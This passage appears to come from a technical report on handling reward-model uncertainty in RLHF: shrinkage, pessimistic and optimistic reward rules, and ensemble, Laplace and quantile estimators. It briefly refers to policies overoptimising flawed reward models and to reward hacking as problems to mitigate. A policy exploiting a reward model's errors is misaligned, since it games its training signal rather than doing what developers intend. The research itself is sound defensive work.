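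*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same reasoning to agents that act over many time steps. The policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward also has the least expected regret. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat this as a drawback because planning for the expected reward will, they write, "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

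*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows more generally that a risk-neutral agent in a known environment can discard its observations and keep only the posterior over the unknown state. The agent may need the whole posterior, because its utility can depend on the state in any way, but it needs only the posterior mean when the unknown is the reward itself.

This argument favours answer A over answer B in the earlier example, where the ensemble gave A an average score of 2.0 with a wide spread and B an average of 1.7 with hardly any. It assumes that the averages are correct posterior means, that the developer is risk-neutral, that nobody will learn more about the reward later, and that no later step transforms the scores non-linearly.

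### Shrinking noisy scores

An unbiased raw score is not necessarily a posterior mean. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the pick to be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook example in which three options are all worth 0 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. Best-of-n sampling also picks the highest estimate, so the winner among 30 equally good answers will, on average, look better than it is by about two standard deviations of the scoring error.

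Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a score equals the true reward plus independent normal noise with variance $v$, the posterior mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{score}] = \frac{\text{score}}{1+v}.$$

| Answer | Raw score | Noise variance | Posterior mean |
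|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

C has the higher raw score (3 versus 2), but D has the higher expected reward (1.33 versus 0.60). The ranking reverses even without risk aversion. A risk-neutral later stage that receives the expected rewards does not need the noise variances, but one that receives only the raw scores cannot recover the right order. Developers who discard the variances should therefore shrink the scores first.

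Shrinkage pulls scores towards the prior mean from both sides, so a score of −3 with noise variance 4 rises to −0.6, whereas a penalty would lower it further. The size of the correction depends on both the score and the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 10, a score of 20 shrinks to about 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave it at 10, still far above any reliable score.

*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that two simpler rules can do arbitrarily badly compared with picking the highest posterior mean. In its model, each of $n$ boxes holds a hidden reward, and the chooser sees a noisy estimate of each and knows how noisy it is. Picking the highest estimate can fail this badly with only about $\log n$ very noisy boxes among many noiseless ones, since one of the noisy boxes nearly always has the top estimate. Subtracting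 a multiple of the noise's standard deviation from each estimate can fail just as badly, even with the best choice of multiple, because a small multiple still allows the worst boxes to be picked and a large one rules out good boxes with modest noise.

Their own rule ignores a randomly chosen share of the noisiest boxes and takes the highest estimate among the rest. Using only the order of the noise levels, it achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible reward if a fixed share of the boxes have low noise. An uncertainty estimate for a reward model could likewise be useful even if its scale were wrong, provided it identified the least reliable scores.

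Shrinkage requires a prior, which the example above assumed. For a reward model, a natural centre for the prior is the average score of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. The right adjustment also depends on the distribution of the errors. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues give a case in which the true reward is either −1 or 1 and the error is either −10 or 10. An estimate of 9 then means the reward is −1, and an estimate of −9 means it is 1.

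Averaging an ensemble does not by itself produce posterior means, because errors that all its members share, such as overrating long answers, remain in the average. Overoptimisation is a sign of such errors. If the score of every answer the policy might write were the correct posterior mean, the true reward of the selected answers would match their scores on average, however hard the developer optimised. The falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues repeatedly measured therefore show that the proxies' scores were not posterior means, but not that a variance penalty is the right fix.

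### Taking the mean last

A Bradley-Terry score measures the log-odds of winning a comparison, and developers may care about something other than log-odds. Suppose the goal is to beat a baseline answer whose score is 0, and the five scores for answer A are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A's predicted chances of winning are then 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98, which average 0.81. Answer B, whose scores are all close to 1.7, has a predicted chance of about 0.85, so B is the better choice even for a risk-neutral developer who only counts wins.

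Converting A's average score of 2.0 into a probability would give 0.88, which ignores the disagreement between ensemble members and is too high. The curve flattens at high scores, so members that score A above the average raise its mean probability less than members that score it below the average reduce it. The averaging therefore has to come after every non-linear step, which may include clipping, a pass mark or the division by the standard deviation in GRPO.

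Shrinkage can also change how fast a policy learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "reward variance" in a third sense, to mean the spread of one reward model's scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is that variance averaged over the training prompts. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still train a policy slowly if it gives all likely answers nearly the same score.

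If the noise variance is 4 for every answer, shrinkage divides all scores by 5 and their variance by 25, which raises this lower bound on training time almost threefold. Learning slowly from unreliable scores seems sensible, but GRPO would undo the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

### Guarantees for using the fitted reward as it is

Developers rarely have a posterior. They fit one reward function to the comparisons and treat it as correct. Theorists call this greedy and study how quickly the resulting policy approaches the best one as comparisons accumulate. Earlier algorithms with strong guarantees added a bonus for uncertainty when they could collect new data and subtracted a penalty for it when they could not.

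*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved that neither adjustment is needed to reach the same rates under the KL-regularised objective. When new judgements arrive each round, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

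The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy keeps each answer's probability between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy's answers therefore also cover the trained policy's answers to some extent. Without the penalty, the best policy could put all its probability on one answer that the data hardly cover.

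This protection fades quickly as the penalty weakens. For the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed dataset, a sufficient number of comparisons is

$$m \ge \frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta+1}\, \frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is smaller when the data cover the reference policy better, $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The part that depends on $\beta$ is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ and about 80 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. Greedy training may succeed with far less data, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the theorem gives no practical assurance. Wu and colleagues' simulations used six possible actions and $\beta = 1$. The greedy method did about as well as methods with an uncertainty bonus, with slightly higher total regret.

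Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, obtained faster rates by counting only whether the reward model puts the best answer first. The expected loss then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons in a fixed dataset. When new judgements arrive each round, the total loss stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The proof requires the best answer to every prompt to beat all the others by at least a fixed margin under every candidate reward function. Kang reads this as a restriction to answers that differ by an amount users would notice. Many prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have no clear best answer.

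Both theorems also assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. If annotators reward confident errors because they can't check the answers, more labels of the same kind will make the wrong reward function fit better. The theorems strongly support ignoring variance when this assumption holds, the data cover the answers and the KL penalty is substantial. None of these conditions holds when a policy has moved far from its reference and is scored by a reward model with systematic faults.

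### A pessimistic reward

Variance matters to a risk-averse decision maker even when the means are correct. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) considers a decision maker with a posterior over how much welfare each policy produces. If the decision maker's utility is linear in welfare, uncertainty requires no adjustment, but if each extra unit of welfare is worth less than the last, the decision maker should adjust for uncertainty, for example by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

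Another reason for pessimism is distrust of the posterior itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may replace the believed reward distribution $p$ for an answer with a worse one, $Q$, but pays for the change:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that $Q$ sums to 1, gives

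$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The adversary therefore shifts probability towards low rewards. Because $\log(Q^*/p) = -r/\beta - \log Z$, the cost term equals $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log Z$. The expected reward cancels, which leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This value is never higher than the mean. It is also the guaranteed reward that a developer with the utility function $-e^{-r/\beta}$ would accept in place of the uncertain one, so the distrustful developer and this risk-averse one use the same formula.

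Three common rules for combining an ensemble's scores follow from it. As $\beta$ grows, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule, $\min_i r_i$. Between these extremes, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

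where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance and $\kappa_3$ measures skewness. For a normal distribution every term after the second is zero, so the variance-penalised rule $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ is exact with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The rules can give very different results. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the population variance is 2.56.

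| $\beta$ | Weight the adversary gives to the two low scores | Exact $\tilde r$ | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta = 10$ the two results almost coincide. At $\beta = 1$ the variance penalty is too small, because the variance does not reflect that the outlying scores are all low. At $\beta = 0.25$ the variance-penalized score is −3.92, which is below every ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value. But if the ten scores are only a sample from a wider range of plausible rewards, the true reward could be below −2, and even the worst-case rule may overestimate it.

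Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance-penalised rule as a default because ensembles usually have three to ten members, too few to estimate anything beyond the variance well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% for five draws from a normal distribution. A small $\beta$ magnifies that error. With $\beta = 0.1$, each unit of variance lowers the reward by 5 points, which can outweigh any difference in mean score.

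Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune. This sensibly makes pessimism stronger when the policy is free to move further. But the two coefficients need not be equal, as the team says. The policy's coefficient limits how far the policy moves from its reference, while the adversary's represents how little the developer trusts the reward distribution.

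### Scores need a common reference point

Pessimistic rules depend on the constant offset in each reward model's scores, which preference labels don't determine. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them 0 and 1. A worst-case rule compares the answers' lowest scores, 0 and 1, and picks the second answer. If 3 is added to both of the second model's scores, its predicted preferences stay the same, but the lowest scores become 3 and 1 and the rule picks the first answer. Averaging the two models' scores favors the first answer by 0.5 in both cases.

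Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem in robot planning. Their simulated robot was given a reward function written for maps of dirt, grass and targets, then had to cross maps that also contained lava. It inferred a posterior over the reward functions the designer might have meant and planned for the worst case among samples from that posterior. Without a reference point, its route could depend on where the features' arbitrary zero was set. Of the three reference points they tried, the average features from the training map worked best. For a language model, the closest equivalent is to subtract each reward model's average score on the reference policy's answers to the same prompt.

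The robot largely avoided the lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Pessimism penalises whatever the reward model is uncertain about, including improvements. The robot could distinguish unfamiliar dangers from unfamiliar benefits by asking its designer, which the researchers expected to be essential.

Applying the worst case to each answer separately also discards the correlations between errors. Suppose one plausible reward model scores answers E and F at 4 and 0, another scores them at 0 and 4, and both score a safe answer at 1. The worst case is 0 for both E and F and 1 for the safe answer, so the rule chooses the safe answer. But a policy that writes E half the time and F half the time averages 2 under either model. The per-answer rule misses this because it scores E with one reward model and F with the other, although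 only one of the models can be correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared similar options for the robot, taking the worst case either at each step or over the whole route. The step-by-step version is more conservative, but it worked better. They suspect this was because their posterior was only a handful of samples, so a single sample rarely contained the worst case for every type of terrain at once. A small ensemble of reward models may have the same limitation.

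### The optimistic counterpart

Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite signs:

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

The formula $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$ comes from treating policy choice as an inference problem. The derivation defines a yes-or-no variable $O$ for "this answer is optimal" and gives "yes" probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. When the reward is certain, conditioning on $O$ being "yes" gives the usual policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. When the reward is uncertain, the formula gives at least the mean reward, so uncertainty raises the score. For example, an ensemble of eight 2s and two −2s has a mean of 1.2 but gets 1.78 at $\beta = 1$.

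Expected utility is 1.2 if utility equals reward. The inference gives a different value because it treats success as already observed. If the answer is known to be optimal, the reward models that scored it highly become more credible, and at $\beta = 1$ the combined weight of the eight favourable models rises from 80% to over 99%. But a developer choosing a policy has collected no new judgement and only hopes that its answers are good. Hahami and colleagues call the formula Bayesian-optimal only under the assumed probability for $O$ and when robustness is not a concern.

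Optimism makes more sense when the agent can learn from the result. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) shows that an agent uncertain about its environment can explore efficiently with a risk-seeking utility. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) develops this into a training method whose risk-seeking values are upper bounds on the expected value. Such an agent tries an uncertain option, sees the real reward and drops the option if that reward is low. A fixed reward model returns the same overestimate every time, so the agent gets no such correction. A bonus for uncertainty could help choose answers for people to judge, but in the final round of training the same bonus would favour answers that nobody will check.

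### Two stages that share one error

Pessimism that is right for one stage can be too weak for a pipeline of several stages. The calculation below, which is original to this report, extends the normal case of Hahami and colleagues' formula to a developer who uses the same reward model twice, for example in successive rounds of reinforcement learning.

Let the true reward of an answer have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and let stage $i$ have strength $t_i = 1/\beta_i$. The stage multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{t_i\tilde r_i}$, before normalisation, where

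$$t_i\,\tilde r_i = t_i\,\mu - \frac{t_i^2 s^2}{2}.$$

If each stage applies its own penalty, the total penalty in the exponent is $(t_1^2+t_2^2)s^2/2$. But the two stages together optimise the answer with strength $t_1+t_2$, and a single stage of that strength would call for

$$\frac{(t_1+t_2)^2s^2}{2} = \frac{(t_1^2+t_2^2)s^2}{2} + t_1t_2s^2.$$

The separate penalties add up to $t_1t_2s^2$ less than the penalty for the combined optimisation. With $t_1 = t_2 = 2$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, they total 2 instead of 4, so the uncertain answer gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight it should have relative to an answer whose reward is certain. With $k$ equal stages, the separate penalties total only $1/k$ of the required penalty.

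This result assumes that the reward error is normal and identical in both stages, that no new judgements arrive between them, and that each stage reaches its exact optimum. It also assumes that the second stage's KL penalty is relative to the first stage's policy, and that the developer ties pessimism to the strength of optimisation. If the errors in the two stages have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the missing term is $\rho\,t_1t_2s^2$, which is zero when a new reward model makes independent errors. The term is also zero if the second stage's KL penalty is relative to the original reference policy, because the second stage's optimum then doesn't depend on the first stage. Using a fixed $\lambda$ in both stages also removes the term, but the penalty then doesn't adjust to how hard the whole pipeline optimises.

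A risk-neutral developer can use $\mu$ at both stages without any loss. A pessimistic one can correct the second stage by giving it the reward

$$\tilde r_2 = \mu - \Big(t_1 + \frac{t_2}{2}\Big)s^2.$$

In the example, the first stage should use $\mu - 0.5$ and the second $\mu - 1.5$. Computing the second value requires $\mu$, $s^2$ and the strength of the first stage, so the first stage has to pass on more than its penalised score.

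## How reward uncertainty is estimated and how accurate the estimates are

Developers can estimate the variances that shrinkage and penalties require by training several models and measuring their disagreement, finding which weights the training data determine only loosely, training a model to predict the spread of human ratings, or using the probabilities a generative judge assigns to its verdicts. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in the kind of uncertainty they estimate. In the table, $K$ is the number of models or samples.

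| Method | Training | Work to score one answer | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | $K$ reward models | $K$ forward passes | Epistemic |
| LoRA ensemble | $K$ small adapters on one frozen model | $K$ forward passes | Epistemic |
| Head ensemble | $K$ small heads on one frozen model | One forward pass and $K$ heads | Epistemic, in the heads only |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One model with dropout | $K$ runs of the layers after the dropout | Epistemic, roughly |
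| Bayesian linear head | One linear head and a matrix | One forward pass and a matrix product | Epistemic, in the head only |
| Laplace-LoRA | One adapter and its curvature | One forward and one backward pass | Epistemic, in the adapter |
| Mean-and-variance head | One model, on ratings | One forward pass | Aleatoric |
| Quantile head | One model, on ratings | One forward pass | Aleatoric |
| Token probabilities | None beyond the judge | One forward pass | Both, mixed together |
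| Repeated sampling | None beyond the judge | $K$ written verdicts | The judge's inconsistency |

### Ensembles and dropout

To build a full ensemble, a developer trains $K$ reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, sometimes resampling the data for each. Every member scores the new answer, and the ensemble returns

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k - r)^2}.$$

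The reward models in an ensemble tend to agree where the training data determine the reward and to differ where their random starting points still affect it. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and five times as much storage.

A head ensemble takes much less compute. It keeps one language model frozen and trains small networks, called heads, on its embedding $z$, the list of numbers that the model computes for a prompt and answer. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. All the heads share the embedding, so the large model runs only once for each prompt and answer. But this means the heads can differ only in how they turn the embedding into a score. If a valid proof and a plausible but invalid one have the same embedding, each head gives them the same score.

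Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a compromise. It keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. *RewardUQ* trains eight such adapters. They alter the model's internal layers, so they can learn different features, but scoring an answer takes eight passes through the model. In both kinds of ensemble, *RewardUQ* penalizes each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, so that the members don't converge on the same solution and stop disagreeing. Disagreement within any ensemble still can't reveal an error that all its members share.

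Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during scoring and repeats the calculation with different random masks. *RewardUQ* applies this method to a policy trained with DPO. The reward is the scaled log-probability ratio between that policy and the reference policy. Dropout is applied just before the output layer, so only that layer has to run 20 times for 20 masks. The mean of the 20 rewards is $r$, and their standard deviation is $u$. The size of $u$ depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

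### A distribution over one model's weights

A Bayesian linear head replaces many models with a distribution over one set of weights. The score is $r = \theta^\top z$, and the weights $\theta$ start with a normal prior. After training, the Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its width comes from the curvature of the training loss: where the loss rises steeply, the data allow little movement. For Bradley-Terry comparisons the curvature is

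$$H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i),$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, $p_i$ is the predicted preference and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the prior. The variance of a new answer's reward is $z^\top H^{-1} z$.

Suppose the embedding has two features, length and rigour, and a hundred training pairs each differ by one unit in length and not at all in rigour. With every $w_i$ and $\lambda$ set to 1, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 101 for length and 1 for rigour. Whatever their scores, an answer with one unit of length and no rigour has a variance of about 0.01, while an answer with one unit of rigour and no length has a variance of 1.

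*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the method to an already trained reward model whose head has about 512 parameters. Hahami and colleagues note that scoring then takes one forward pass plus a matrix-vector product, and that the computation for this product grows with the square of the embedding's length.

*RewardUQ* leaves out the weights $w_i$, as some earlier work did, because they change whenever $\theta$ does, and keeping them would mean recalculating $H$ each time. Since $w_i$ is never above 0.25, leaving the weights out at least quadruples the apparent information in the data. Where the data outweigh the prior, this cuts the standard deviation at least in half. *RewardUQ* then sets the bounds only half a standard deviation either side of the score, compared with two standard deviations for the MLP heads and dropout.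 The resulting intervals may work well as a tuned signal, but they are much narrower than a literal Bayesian interval.

Laplace-LoRA extends the same idea from the head to an adapter that runs through the whole model. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, first train a LoRA reward model in the usual way, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$. They then calculate the curvature of the loss with respect to the adapter weights, add the prior's $\lambda I$ and invert the result to get a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a new answer, they find the gradient $g$ of the score with respect to those weights and treat the score as a linear function of them. This gives

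$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(r_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}(x,y),\; g^\top \Sigma\, g\big).$$

For a purely linear head, $g$ equals $z$ and the variance reduces to $z^\top H^{-1}z$.

A 16 by 4,096 adapter matrix has 65,536 weights, so their full covariance would have over 4 billion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses a Kronecker factorisation, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes. The factorisation needs only a 16 by 16 table and a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which have about 17 million entries in total.

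Yang and colleagues also combine the method with an ensemble. They average the members' scores and calculate the variance of the average as $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Lambda_i$, where $\Lambda_i$ is the Laplace variance of member $i$. This treats the members' errors as independent and ignores their disagreement. Five members with a variance of 1 each get a combined variance of 0.2, whether they all score an answer 2 or score it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Treating the five as equally plausible descriptions of the reward would give a variance of 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

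### Why scores need centring

The arbitrary offsets that can cause errors in a worst-case rule also distort the spread of an ensemble's scores. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, a second scores them 5 and 4, and a third scores them −1 and −2. All three prefer the first answer by exactly 1 point, so they make identical predictions. Yet the standard deviation of their scores is 3 for each answer. A penalty based on this standard deviation would respond to arbitrary offsets instead of uncertainty.

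*RewardUQ* discourages such offsets in its ensembles by adding a penalty proportional to $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$ to the training loss, which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked, but its own hyperparameter search turned the penalty off for the MLP heads on three of ten base models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead subtract each model's average score on separate calibration data and divide by a scale factor, which also corrects for differences in the models' score ranges. They warn that this global correction leaves prompt-specific offsets. For example, one model may score every answer about medicine a point too high. Subtracting each model's average score for each prompt removes these offsets.

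The Bayesian head has the same problem in a less obvious form. If a feature encodes the subject of the prompt, it has the same value for both answers in every training pair, so the pairs add nothing to the prior's contribution to $H$ for that feature. Every answer on that subject may then get a large variance, even though this variance would cancel when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The variance of the difference between the two answers' rewards, $(z_1 - z_2)^\top H^{-1}(z_1 - z_2)$, avoids this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise subtracts the group's average features from an answer's features to calculate how far the head's weights could move before the answer's advantage might change sign.

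An uncentred score also gives a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied the sigmoid function directly to scores from a strong Bradley-Terry reward model and compared the results with how often the answers were correct. The predicted probability was 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. Bradley-Terry training does not fit this probability, so the error comes from interpreting the score as if it did.

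### Heads that predict a spread

A mean-and-variance head outputs two numbers, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, for a normal distribution of ratings. In Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, the head predicts a separate distribution for each attribute, such as helpfulness or coherence, and adds up the variances. The team tried two ways to train it. Maximum likelihood minimises, up to a constant,

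$$\log \sigma + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $R$ is the observed rating. The best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between the ratings and $\mu$, so the head learns how much ratings of similar answers vary. This is aleatoric uncertainty, plus any error in the mean.

The other method draws a random score $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, with $\alpha$ from a standard normal distribution, and minimises its squared distance from $R$. Averaged over $\alpha$, that loss equals $(\mu - R)^2 + \sigma^2$. It is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, however much people disagree, so a well-trained head would predict zero variance. This method still scored 92.9 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models choose the better of two answers, against 91.7 for maximum likelihood when both started from the same Skywork reward model. A head can therefore improve a reward model's ranking without learning a meaningful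 variance.

To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, Lou and colleagues train three such models and take the largest difference between any two of their scores.

The spread of a reward is much easier to learn from ratings than from comparisons. If each reward is random, the noise moves the predicted preference probability for a given score margin closer to 0.5. The higher-scoring response has about a 0.88 probability of being preferred when the margin is 2 with no noise, and also when the margin is 4 with a noise variance of 8 in the margin. The preference label for one pair is not enough to tell these cases apart.

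A quantile head makes no assumption that ratings follow a normal distribution. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to output a series of quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of ratings should fall below. The pinball loss for quantile level $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau(e) = \tau\max(0,e) + (1-\tau)\max(0,-e),$$

where $e$ is the rating minus the prediction. At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting a point too low costs 0.9 and predicting a point too high costs 0.1, which pushes the prediction up to the 90th percentile. The median serves as the reward and the width of an interval around it as the uncertainty. A held-out set then adjusts the intervals so that they cover a chosen share of ratings.

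Pan and colleagues compared methods on the half of the test answers that each method was most certain about. On the HelpSteer dataset, the mean squared error was 0.387 for their method, 0.433 for a deep ensemble and 0.437 for Monte Carlo dropout. A baseline with no uncertainty estimate, tested on random halves, had an error of 0.611. The methods make different point predictions, so a lower error may come from better predictions instead of a better choice of answers. The pinball loss only trains the intervals to match the spread of ratings where there are data, though the team also expects them to widen on unfamiliar answers.

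*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) tries to estimate a preference separately from the strength of the evidence for it. Its model takes $N$ example comparisons in its prompt and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer is preferred. The distribution has mean $\mu$ and concentration $\tau$, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\tau+1)$. At a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 when $\tau = 2$ and 0.05 when $\tau = 100$.

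However, the team's own theorem gives the ideal concentration for a uniform prior as $\tau^* = 2 + N/\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $\lambda$ is a training setting. This value doesn't depend on what the answers are. A fully trained model would therefore output the same $\tau$ for two strange answers as for two familiar ones, so $\tau$ can't replace an ensemble's spread or a Laplace variance.

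### Generative judges

For a generative judge, the uncertainty estimate that needs the least compute uses the probabilities of the judge's verdict tokens. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) takes the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" from one forward pass and calculates their entropy, which is highest when the two are equally likely. This entropy does not distinguish disagreement between people from gaps in the judge's knowledge.

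Like NVIDIA, Agnihotri and Kapoor present the options in both orders and average the results. Without that step, an ordinary token-probability judge lost 8.8 points of accuracy on the RM-Bench test.

Repeated sampling estimates uncertainty from how much a judge's verdicts vary when it evaluates the same case several times. It works even when a provider hides the token probabilities, but the judge must write a full verdict for each sample. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such measures rank cases well from certain to uncertain but do not translate directly into probabilities.

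Training affects how well the variation among a model's repeated predictions indicates their error. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) sampled repeated numerical predictions from language models and compared their standard deviation with the actual error. The two matched best when training had rewarded the whole distribution of predictions, and less well after ordinary fine-tuning or training that rewarded low squared error.

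### The RewardUQ comparison

Most studies of uncertain rewards use one estimation method and measure its effect on a policy without first evaluating the estimates. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares the estimates from four methods: MLP heads, LoRA ensembles, DPO-based dropout and the Bayesian linear head.

The team measures calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predicted preferences into bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

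$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{mean prediction in } B_m\big|.$$

If a bin's predictions average 0.8 and 70% of them come true, its gap is 0.1. Each pair is counted in both orders, so half of the outcomes are true, and a model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero even if it has learned nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead rely on measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a probability and its outcome, which also penalises uninformative predictions.

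ECE tests the predicted preference, not the error bars. For those, *RewardUQ* combines the top of one answer's reward interval with the bottom of the other's to get the highest plausible preference, and does the reverse for the lowest. A second calibration error counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside these bounds. Very wide bounds always pass, so the team also checks whether the two reward intervals overlap. If they do not, the prediction counts as confident. A good model makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones, and a ranking score combines the two:

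$$\text{RS}_{0.2} = \frac{\text{confident correct}}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident wrong}}{(1-a) + 0.2a},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and both numerators are shares of all pairs.

Accuracy can outweigh the quality of the uncertainty estimate in this score. For example, a model scores 0.46 if it ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its predictions are confident and correct for 50% of all pairs and confident but wrong for 5%. Shrinking its error bars to zero makes every prediction confident, yet lowers the score only to 0.40. A model with 90% accuracy and no error bars scores 0.62.

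The team started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require. The three training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). Using held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the team chose the settings with the best ranking score among those that gave reasonable calibration. They ran the final tests on RewardBench.

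The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP heads did better when the training set was UltraFeedback. Initialisation and model size mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian and MLP heads gained the most from starting with Skywork models, as expected, since they cannot change their embeddings. They did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout when they started from ordinary Qwen3 models. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence, because confident correct predictions increased faster than confident wrong ones decreased.

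Calibration varied less, with expected calibration error generally below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, though the bounds from MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were much worse than those on smaller ones. The smallest models' predictions clustered near 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

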